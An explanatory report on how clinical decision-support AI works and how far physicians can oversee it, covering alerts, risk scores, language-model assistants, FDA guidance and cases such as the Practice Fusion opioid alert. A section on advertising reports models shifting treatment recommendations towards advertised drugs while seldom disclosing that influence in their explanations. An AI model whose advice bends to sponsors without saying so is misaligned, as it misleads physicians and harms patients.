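# Physician oversight of clinical decision-support AI and the transparency of its design criteria

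## How clinical decision-support AI works and where the physician comes in

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, alerts or recommendations. Much of it runs inside the electronic health record, the digital chart in which hospitals and practices keep diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and notes. The oldest tools apply simple rules. Newer ones estimate a patient's risk from the records of earlier patients, or answer a physician's questions in prose. In most cases a physician reads the output and decides what to do about it. How well she can judge the output depends on how the software produced it, and most of that process happens before she sees anything on her screen.

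### Three kinds of tool

A rule-based alert consists of a condition and a message. If a physician orders a drug that interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes, a warning opens and she has to respond before going on. Anyone who has the text of a rule can work out when its alert will appear. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people who receive, build or govern such alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Clinicians there found warnings about drug interactions and allergies helpful, though often just as "good to know". They also complained of alerts that were technically accurate but irrelevant, because the rule did not account for some fact in the chart that should have prevented the alert.

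A predictive score estimates how likely something is to happen to a particular patient. The usual hospital example is sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The developer takes the records of many past patients, some of whom developed sepsis, and fits a formula that gives high values to patients who resemble those who did. In the simplest version, logistic regression, each input x (temperature, heart rate, a laboratory value) has a weight w. The software adds up z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where b is a constant, and converts the sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weights are calculated from the data rather than chosen by a person. In larger models, the inputs combine in so many ways that a person can learn little from reading the weights.

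The third kind, the language-model assistant, answers clinical questions in prose. OpenEvidence is a widely used American example. According to the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, it uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a curated set of sources and a language model then writes an answer from the results, with citations. Other assistants summarise the patient's own chart. Spichak, a correspondent for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports that clinicians regularly use general-purpose models as well as those made for medicine.

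### One patient, step by step

Mr. Hale, an invented patient, is 71 and in hospital with a kidney infection. He takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, for an irregular heartbeat. His chart lists a penicillin allergy based on a mild rash in childhood. His physician is about to order the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and the hospital uses all three kinds of tool.

The software begins by collecting data. The interaction rule needs only the new order and the medication list, while the sepsis score uses age, temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. The software cannot use information that is missing from the record. Mr. Hale's daughter, for example, has told a nurse that her father seems confused, which can be a sign of sepsis, but the nurse has not entered it yet. The software also uses incorrect entries. One clinician told Khan and Schnipper that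 some charts list itching, a common side effect of opioids, as an allergy, so every new opioid order triggers a warning.

The sepsis tool in this hospital next filters the data, keeping only measurements from the past 24 hours. Mr. Hale's systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two figures) is usually about 160 at clinic visits, and today it is 112. That would be unremarkable in most people but is a steep fall for him, and the filter has removed the older readings that show this.

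Each tool has to connect the remaining information to medical knowledge. The rule looks up a pair of drugs in a table, which lists trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and warfarin as a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. For the sepsis score, the developer made the connection in advance by fitting the formula to past patients. The assistant makes it when the physician asks which antibiotic suits a man with a kidney infection who takes warfarin and once had a rash from penicillin. The software turns her question into a search and retrieves passages from guidelines and trial reports. One of the trials may have enrolled mostly younger women, so the physician has to judge whether its result applies to Mr. Hale, even if the passage closely matches her question.

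Scoring and ranking come next. For Mr. Hale, the sum z is 0.75, which gives a probability of 0.68 and a displayed score of 68 out of 100. The assistant ranks the retrieved passages by how closely they match the question and passes only the top few to the language model.

The software then compares the score with the alert threshold and interrupts or notifies someone if the score is at or above it. Here the threshold is 60, so a score of 68 triggers an alert. The interaction rule also has a cut-off, since the hospital shows only drug pairs that the table grades as severe. The assistant has no alarm, and its closest equivalent to a threshold is the number of passages that reach the model.

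The physician sees nothing until this point. A pop-up names the two drugs and warns of bleeding. A banner shows the sepsis score. The assistant's answer recommends ceftriaxone, another antibiotic, and cites two guidelines. The last step is her response. She cancels the first order, prescribes ceftriaxone, and goes to the bedside, where she finds Mr. Hale confused and orders blood cultures. She could also have overridden (dismissed) either alert, rightly or wrongly.

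The physician can see the display and the response, but not the five steps before them (collection, filtering, matching, scoring and the comparison with a threshold). She can reconstruct some of those steps by reading the chart and following the assistant's citations to the guidelines. She cannot see which papers the search passed over, and although the older blood pressure readings are still in the chart, nothing on her screen shows that the score left them out. If the score had been 58, no banner would have appeared, and she would not have known how close it was unless the hospital displays scores below the threshold. Developers and hospital committees chose the 24-hour window, the table of drug pairs and the threshold of 60 long before Mr. Hale fell ill.

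The timing of the output also varies. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes two arrangements. In a sequential workflow, the clinician reviews the case first, then sees the software's output and makes a final decision. In a concurrent workflow, the output is available from the start. Mr. Hale's interaction warning is close to the sequential pattern because it appeared after his physician had chosen a drug. A sepsis score that is already on the screen when she opens the chart is concurrent. She has no earlier judgement to compare it with, which may make over-reliance more likely.

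### Four measures of performance

Developers and researchers use a few standard measures to describe how well a predictive tool works. Ten patients are enough to show how each measure is calculated. Their scores come from the invented sepsis tool, with its threshold of 60.

| Patient | Score | Alert? | Sepsis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 84 | yes | no |
| 3 | 77 | yes | yes |
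| 4 (Mr. Hale) | 68 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 63 | yes | no |
| 6 | 52 | no | no |
| 7 | 45 | no | yes |
| 8 | 33 | no | no |
| 9 | 21 | no | no |
| 10 | 12 | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. Four patients had sepsis and the tool flagged three of them, so its sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the tool does not flag, here four of six, or 67%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here three of five, or 60%.

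The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the tool scores a random true case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the four cases with each of the six non-cases gives 24 pairs. Patient 1 outscores all six non-cases, patients 3 and 4 outscore five each, and patient 7 outscores three. The case therefore has the higher score in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

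AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 adds a correct alert for patient 7 and a false alert for patient 6. Sensitivity rises to 100%, specificity falls to 50% and PPV falls to 57%, but the AUROC is still 0.79. A hospital that knows only the AUROC cannot work out how many alerts its staff will receive or how many will be false.

PPV depends on how common the condition is. Four cases in ten patients is far more sepsis than an ordinary ward has. Suppose the same tool, with the threshold back at 60, runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. It flags 15 of those 20 and a third of the other 980, or about 327 people. Only 15 of about 342 alerts are correct, a PPV of about 4%, although sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

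The physician at the bedside directly experiences only one of these measures. She receives the alerts and eventually learns which were right, so she forms a rough idea of PPV. Sensitivity is much harder for her to observe because missed cases, like patient 7, produce no alert. "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it," one clinician told Khan and Schnipper about the hospital's sepsis warning. This is good evidence of how the alert feels to work with, but not of how many cases it misses. Finding that out requires reviewing the records of patients it never flagged.

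None of this applies directly to language-model assistants, whose output is a paragraph of text. Someone has to grade the answers first, and graders can disagree about what makes a good answer. When a study found that general models outperformed OpenEvidence on benchmarks, a heated dispute followed. Spichak notes that there are few independent evaluations and little data on whether either type of model improves patient outcomes.

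### From advice to delegated action

Mr. Hale's physician made every decision herself, but software can take on more than it did in his case. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) proposes a five-level scale for how much it takes on. The levels and their names come from that paper, and the examples here apply them to Mr. Hale.

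| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The assistant summarises a guideline on kidney infection. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The assistant recommends ceftriaxone for Mr. Hale. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software drafts the ceftriaxone order and the physician signs it. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | At a score of 60 the software orders blood cultures itself, within limits fixed beforehand. |
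| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software runs his treatment over several days and changes it as results come in. |

The most important boundaries are those between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the software prepares actions that are ready to carry out, but a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for each one. At A3, that case-by-case authorisation is no longer required. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, also makes the second distinction, treating an order that software drafts for approval as a different degree of agency from one that it places alone. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* sets out a rival scale from L0 to L5, in which software moves from advice to delegated execution at Level 3.

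Levels on the scale apply to tasks in a particular workflow, not to products. The same assistant can be at A1 when it suggests an antibiotic and at A2 when it fills in the order form. The level depends on who has the authority to act. Liu and Liu record separately how strongly the software influences the decision, so a physician who signs every draft without reading it is formally working at A2, even though the software decides in practice. To address this, they require informed authorisation and controls that keep human review effective. Their paper is a viewpoint, and they say that others have yet to test whether different people would assign the same tool to the same level.

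Utah, which has already let an AI system renew prescriptions, posted a draft law on 24 November 2026 that makes similar distinctions. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision", which roughly covers A0 to A2. A directive system acts first, following a protocol written and approved in advance, and the provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose or prescribe without a provider evaluating that particular output before it reaches the patient.

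Most of what follows concerns A1 and A2, where a person still decides and where most of the practice is. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes even current agentic systems, which carry out several steps in a row, as substantially human-supervised. Patients seem to want this supervision. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports a Gallup poll in which over half of American adults said they would accept AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions, provided a clinician can review and override them.

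### How many physicians use these tools

Estimates of how many physicians use AI depend on what a survey counts as use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February, and its summary reports professional use at over 80%. The exact figure, 81%, includes 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offers. In their own practice, 72% had at least one of 17 listed uses, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

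A good part of that is paperwork, such as drafting visit notes and discharge instructions. The uses closest to decision support are these:

| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Physicians' use of AI to summarize literature has tripled in two years, while their use of it to help with diagnosis has grown slowly. Doximity, an online network for physicians that offers its own AI tools, found overall use at 63% between November 2025 and January 2026, up from 47% the previous spring. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of physicians in Doximity's newest survey said they use AI daily. Doximity has a commercial interest in high numbers, but the medical association's figures also show use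 rising.

Usage logs are more precise than surveys. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises research published in *JAMA* in October 2026 on 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the group submitted 270 million queries over that period. Of these, 51.9% concerned clinical decision-making, mainly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The company claims that over 40% of American physicians consult the product every day, which can't be checked against a monthly count covering three professions. The more important result for oversight is that clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they have the least knowledge to check an answer against.

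Hospitals install alerts and risk scores, and physicians simply receive them. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals reported having predictive AI in their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier, most commonly to estimate inpatients' risks. A physician in one of these hospitals may work with a risk score on every shift without thinking of herself as an AI user. Generative AI, which includes language-model assistants, was in the records of 31.5% of hospitals, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

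## Design criteria and who sets them

Design criteria are the eight kinds of choices people make when they build or configure a tool: its inputs, sources, predicted outcome, ranking, threshold, suppression rules, patient coverage and message wording. In Mr. Hale's hospital, they included the 24-hour window that removed his usual blood pressure and the threshold of 60 for a sepsis alert.

### Eight choices behind each output

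The developer first decides which patients the tool will assess. Suppose a sepsis score is meant for adults on general wards. If staff also switch it on in the maternity unit, it will score women in labour, whose heart rates rise for reasons unrelated to infection. An obstetrician would probably notice that the scores make little sense. If the tool leaves out patients waiting in the emergency department, their physicians see no alert, just as they would if the tool had rated those patients low risk.

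Inputs are the data the tool uses about each patient. A bad choice can leave out something important, like Mr. Hale's earlier readings, or bring in something misleading. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. These have no real bearing on stroke but mark patients who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor. Race is a more disputed input. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 against using race and ethnicity to interpret lung-function tests, because physicians were missing lung disease in Black patients. A physician can question an input only if the screen lists it along with the score.

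Tools that recommend treatment also depend on which evidence sources they use and how recent those sources are. An assistant whose guidelines end in 2024 can recommend a drug that a 2025 trial found harmful. A specialist who knows the trial may notice, but a physician working outside their own field probably won't, because the answer will cite real guidelines and read well.

Tools often predict a substitute for the outcome physicians care about. Past records don't reliably show who had sepsis, so a developer might count every patient with a sepsis billing code as a case. The tool then learns to predict who will receive the code, which partly reflects the hospital's billing habits. It can predict the code accurately without predicting sepsis well, and physicians can't tell this from any single patient's score.

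A physician will notice if the assistant ranks a penicillin first for Mr. Hale. She is much less likely to notice a slight preference for the more expensive of two suitable drugs.

Clinicians notice when an alert threshold is too low, because false alerts pile up, but not when it is too high. The same is true of suppression rules, which keep an alert from appearing in certain circumstances. For example, a rule might hide the sepsis banner once a patient is on antibiotics. Clinicians see the irrelevant warnings that appear when there are too few rules, which Khan and Schnipper's interviewees described, but not the necessary warnings that are hidden when there are too many.

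Wording is the easiest criterion to inspect. A banner can read "sepsis score 68" or "probable sepsis, start antibiotics", and the second encourages treatment more strongly, based on the same evidence. The physician can judge the words but does not see the earlier drafts or who edited them.

### Practice Fusion and the opioid alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave medical practices its electronic health record software for free and earned part of its revenue from drug companies that paid it to create alerts. One of those alerts led to the first criminal case against a health records software vendor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, gives an unusually complete account of how the alert came about.

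Practice Fusion and an opioid manufacturer began talks in autumn 2013. Court documents call the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X"; Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020). The two companies first discussed software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. They dropped that idea and developed an alert to increase sales. The manufacturer was worried that doctors had begun prescribing lower doses. In March 2015 Practice Fusion's staff offered to base an alert on the "brand objectives" of the manufacturer's three extended-release opioids. Those objectives included reaching patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which are less dangerous and earned the manufacturer less.

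Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the manufacturer would earn back 5.8 to 7.8 times its cost. A revised model predicted 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. The manufacturer agreed to pay $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records, or $959,700 in all. Under the contract's written terms, the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of the manufacturer's products.

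The manufacturer's director of eMarketing reviewed drafts of the alert and asked for a reference to extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience in treating pain, approved the change. That same month, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It recommended trying other treatments first and starting patients who needed an opioid on an immediate-release one. People at both companies read the guideline but left its recommendations out of the alert. At the manufacturer's request, they took a list of treatments from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and added opioids to it. They did not use the article's advice on screening patients for addiction.

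The alert went live in July 2016 and had three parts. The first prompted clinicians to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients with a chronic pain diagnosis or with at least two scores of 4 or more in three months. The third called for a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine options, including "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". The criteria did not require the pain to be severe or even chronic, so a patient with a sprained ankle in May and a toothache in July could bring up the menu.

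By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared in 21 million visits, to 97,000 clinicians. In a presentation to the manufacturer, Practice Fusion reported a general shift from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also reported that extended-release opioids had done worst of the treatments it compared, with pain falling in only 39% of the patients who took them. One of the manufacturer's lawyers considered pausing the programme, but it continued until spring 2019, by which time the alert had appeared about 230 million times.

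Clinicians who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The statement gives no figures for the difference, and clinicians who treat pain more often would have seen the alert more often anyway, so the number of prescriptions the alert caused is unknown.

The settlement followed on 27 January 2020, the date of a notice from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, 2020). Just over $26 million was criminal fines and forfeiture for the opioid alert scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. About $118.6 million settled civil claims, including claims about thirteen other sponsored alert arrangements and about false statements to the body that certified the software. The government alleged that drug companies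 had chosen guidelines, set the criteria for triggering alerts and in some cases drafted the text. Apart from what Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case, these remain allegations. The company removed all its sponsored alerts, and an independent organisation must now approve any new one.

A prescriber in 2017 who knew the CDC guideline could have noticed that the menu put extended-release opioids beside physical therapy and acetaminophen, with no conditions attached. But checking the alert against the chart would have revealed nothing wrong, because the pain scores were real. The menu's alphabetical order gave no clue either. The companies had planned the messages as unbranded, and the menu named no sponsor. She could not have learned from the screen that a marketing department had paid for the alert, that its designers had rejected a check for substance abuse, or that they measured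 success in prescriptions.

### When the tool predicts the wrong thing

Practice Fusion set out to sell a product, but a design can also go wrong when nobody intends harm, as Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in *Science* in 2019. They studied an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give extra attention to people with complex needs. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes the study's design and results.

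The algorithm gives each patient a risk score. Patients in the 97th percentile and above qualify for the programme automatically. For those between the 55th and 96th percentiles, the decision depends partly on the patient's doctor. The researchers found that at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Among the patients who qualified automatically, 17.7% were Black. The researchers calculated that without the bias the share would have been 46.5%.

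The cause was the developer's decision to predict future health-care costs as a stand-in for future health needs. Sicker people generally cost more, which made the choice reasonable on its face, but Black patients receive less treatment than equally ill white patients and therefore generate lower costs. A Black patient who costs $5,000 a year is on average sicker than a white patient who costs the same.

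The algorithm was designed to predict costs, and it did so well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so a test of how accurately it predicted costs would have found no racial bias. The researchers found the problem only because they compared the scores with the number of illnesses patients had.

A physician looking at one patient's score could not have made that comparison. If she knew the patient well, she might have thought a score in the 80th percentile too low and asked for a place in the programme anyway. That would have helped one patient, but she would have seen an ordinary software error, with no sign that it affected Black patients in general. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* makes the similar point that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect years of undertreatment.

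The same paper cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. This is less of a limitation because the manufacturer found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target, which combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions and reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The researchers noted that cost was a typical target for algorithms of this kind, but their paper did not name the product. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight of the largest health insurers declined to comment. A physician who read about the study in 2019 would have had to ask her own health system whether its score had the same target.

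### Watson for Oncology and borrowed judgement

IBM's Watson for Oncology was an early attempt to do what language-model assistants do now. It read a cancer patient's records, drew on guidelines and literature, and sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Its knowledge base came mainly from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, and from specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. This description comes from *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review that includes 26 studies of Watson.

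In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the documents attributed the errors to how IBM's engineers and the hospital's doctors had trained the system. They had used a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real ones, and had relied on the treatment preferences of a few specialists.

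IBM called the account neither accurate nor timely, and told Fortune (2018) that Watson was by then helping to treat 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the unsafe recommendations had come up in system testing and had not gone to patients (Advisory Board, 2018). The hospital added that it had first supplied data from real patients and that IBM had decided to switch to synthetic cases. No one showed that the errors had harmed anybody. But a physician in Seoul or Bangkok who saw "recommended" on her screen could not tell whether the recommendation was based on a guideline, a trial or one New York specialist's preference.

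Later studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with the hospital's own cancer team. Wu and colleagues give a range from 23.2% to 95.83%, but their results also include a Chinese study of 42 patients with stomach cancer in which agreement was 11.9%. These rates depend heavily on what counts as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if Watson rated the team's choice either "recommended" or "for consideration". In one study of 1,301 Chinese breast cancer patients, agreement by that definition was 69.4%, but Watson had "recommended" the team's treatment in only 25.1% of cases.

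The reasons clinicians disagreed with Watson are more informative about its design. In a study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, clinicians attributed 48% of the disagreements to differences in clinical judgement, 11% to treatments unavailable in China, and 33% to inconsistencies between Watson's advice and the American guidelines it was supposed to be based on. In South Korea, agreement on metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after insurers began to cover newer biological drugs, because Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy.

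Agreement rates don't show whether Watson's advice or the physicians' decisions were right. Two colorectal studies found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived longer, but Wu and colleagues point out that advanced cancer was associated with both lower agreement and shorter survival, which could explain the result. An American study of 88 breast cancer cases is more useful for assessing oversight. Oncologists with little experience of breast cancer agreed with Watson's advice 62.5% of the time before seeing it and 87.9% afterwards, while agreement among breast cancer specialists stayed at 80.8%. The less experienced doctors may have learned from the advice or deferred to it. In either case, the judgements of the people who trained Watson had the most effect on these doctors, who were less able to check them than the specialists were.

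### What shapes a language-model assistant's answers

Today's assistants can search far more material than Watson held, so the choice of sources matters even more. OpenEvidence (2024) says its software sifts tens of millions of documents and other pieces of information. Some of that material comes through agreements with publishers. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, written for people who publish research that drug companies fund, mentions a partnership with the publisher Wiley. The JAMA Network, a group of leading medical journals, also licenses content to the company. Without such an agreement, a developer's software may have access only to an article's abstract. Answers can therefore lean towards journals that signed a contract, and a physician reading the citations would see only that they come from good journals.

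These agreements also tie the companies to the people who evaluate them. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article, the large study of OpenEvidence's users that Harvard Medical School announced in October 2026 appeared in *JAMA*, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. Their involvement leaves little room for bias in counts of usage, but it would leave much more in tests of whether the answers are correct.

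After the search, the software has to rank what it found. In July 2026, OpenEvidence added a feature that shows the quality of the literature behind an answer. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, reports that an AI model grades the literature using GRADE, a standard framework for rating how far to trust medical evidence. The feature gives physicians a criterion they previously had to work out for themselves, but it covers only the studies in the answer, not those the search missed.

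A clinical AI tool can misread research even when its sources are good. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes medication errors in OpenEvidence's answers, including a dangerously high dose and misread research. A pharmacist would catch the dose from the output alone, but someone has to open the paper to catch the misread research. The editorial accompanying the *JAMA* study also warned that a reference doesn't guarantee that the interpretation is correct or fits the patient.

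Language models also rank treatments without explicit criteria. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, collected 35,055 answers and counted which treatments the models recommended. In a typical case, the most frequently recommended psychotherapy appeared in 84% of the answers. Drug recommendations varied more, and the most common one appeared in 60%. A treatment may dominate because it has the best evidence, but a physician who asks once sees one answer and can't tell whether other suitable therapies are missing because their evidence is weak or because the model tends to repeat the same one.

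Developers also give the model standing instructions, which precede every question and which users normally do not see. Developers might use them to make the model favor guidelines over single trials, keep answers short or avoid certain subjects. Two assistants with the same model and library can give different advice because their instructions differ. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such details private, partly because rivals may want them. Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that in October the two companies settled two lawsuits involving claims of corporate espionage.

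### Advertising beside the answer

OpenEvidence is free for clinicians and funded by advertising. The company says advertisers cannot influence its answers because the advertisements and the answers come from "fully unconnected systems". It also labels advertisements. The policy dates from August 2024, and the company reserves the right to change it at any time.

The separation matters because language models respond to advertisements that reach them. In a study published in November 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same 33 clinical cases, either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.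 In four of the cases, they went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. The advertisements mostly shifted the choice among appropriate drugs and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable ones, so a physician reading a single answer would have had no reason to object. When the models explained their choices in free text, only 29.9% of the answers mentioned the advertisement.

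The effect differed between companies. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), it exceeded 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 for OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models in the test showed no clear effect. The test used the February 2026 versions of these consumer products. This suggests that a model's susceptibility to advertising depends on how its developer builds and trains it, and that developers can reduce it.

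The researchers put the advertisement into the model's input, whereas OpenEvidence's policy is to keep advertising out. If the company follows that policy, the experiment doesn't apply to its answers. Outsiders have only the company's word that it does, but they could test this in the way the researchers recommend, by asking the same questions with and without promotional content and comparing the answers.

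Even if advertising does not affect an AI tool's answer, the physician reads that answer with an advertisement next to it. EBSCO, which sells a competing product, objects to this, citing the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' rule against selling advertisements to appear beside editorial content about the same product. It contends that some AI tools do this. EBSCO would gain if hospitals avoided free tools, but the rule is real and the concern is old. *Drug company gifts, meals, and payments to doctors lead to worse prescribing* (Ferdinand, 2026) reports on a Cochrane review of 93 studies in which doctors who accepted gifts, meals, or payments prescribed less appropriately and at higher cost. The review is indirect evidence at best, because it did not concern AI and an advertisement is a weaker inducement than a meal or a payment.

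Drug companies can also influence the answers AI tools give through the published literature. Everson (2026) asks how visible and useful "our evidence" is when AI tools answer scientific questions in *The invisible influencer*, a November 2026 article from a communications agency that works for the industry. Publishing trials that search software can find is legitimate, and companies run many of the trials that physicians need. But separating advertisements from answers does not remove this commercial influence. A physician can look for it by checking who funded the cited studies.

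### Who can change what

The division of control varies with the product and the contract. The usual pattern is roughly this:

| Who | Alerts and risk scores | Language-model assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Predicted outcome, inputs, formula, default threshold | Sources, search and ranking, underlying model, standing instructions, advertising |
| Hospital | Wards and patients covered, alert threshold, suppression rules, often the wording | Whether to install the tool and which parts of the chart it can read |
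| Physician | Little beyond the response to each alert | The question, any follow-up questions, and which citations to open |

Hospitals have the most control over rule-based alerts, which their own staff often write. They can usually change the threshold of a predictive score, but this does not correct the developer's earlier mistakes. If a health system using the cost-based algorithm had lowered its cut-off from the 97th percentile to the 90th, it would have enrolled more patients of every race, but Black patients would still have ranked below white patients who were no sicker. Only changing what the algorithm predicted could correct that, and in practice the manufacturer had to make the change.

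Language-model assistants leave hospitals with fewer settings to adjust, and until recently many physicians used them without involving the hospital. That may change now that OpenEvidence offers to deploy its platform across whole hospital systems at no charge, as Hughes (2026) reported on 4 December in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. A hospital that signs up gains a formal relationship with the developer, which it could use to ask about sources, instructions and advertising, though it may have less bargaining power than a paying customer.

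Physicians have more influence over an assistant than over an alert because they write the question. Mr. Hale's physician could ask for every suitable antibiotic instead of the best one, or ask what evidence points the other way. Some experimental evidence from outside medicine supports this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that tended to recommend sponsored products and found that a user request of about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words) removed the tendency in all of them. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs policymakers' attention. A similar request might bring out alternatives that a medical assistant ranked lower, but it can't retrieve a study that the developer left out of the search.

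## What independent review requires

In the United States, a physician's ability to check a tool's reasoning helps determine whether the government checks the tool as well. Software for diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on where the exemption ends. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

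- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors and genetic sequencers.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides.

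The last criterion concerns the software's intended purpose, so a developer can meet it by supplying the right information, even if few physicians read it. FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests, but it does not ask for evidence that users catch mistakes. FDA does not review software that qualifies, so the physician's check may be the only one.

### What FDA wants the physician to see

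FDA's recommendations are not binding, and a developer can satisfy the criterion in another way. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the full text, sets out what the agency recommends giving the physician:

- the tool's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, with enough about the data and study results for her to judge whether they apply to her own patients;
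- with each output, the relevant facts about this patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

Only the last item changes from patient to patient. The rest is disclosure, which a physician could read once, on a quiet afternoon.

Two of FDA's examples show how demanding the standard can be. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and its developer published a summary of its performance, but FDA still classes it as a device. The physician cannot tell which facts the tool took from the record, how its development and test data differed, or which variables influenced the suggestion. A second tool ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It lists its inputs, but it does not meet the standard because it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

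A physician who cannot open the articles that a language-model assistant cites has the same problem as the user of the tool in the depression example. But FDA does not discuss these assistants. The law firm Covington calls the guidance silent on AI, and the text says little about AI beyond listing machine learning among the methods a developer might describe.

### Urgent decisions and single answers

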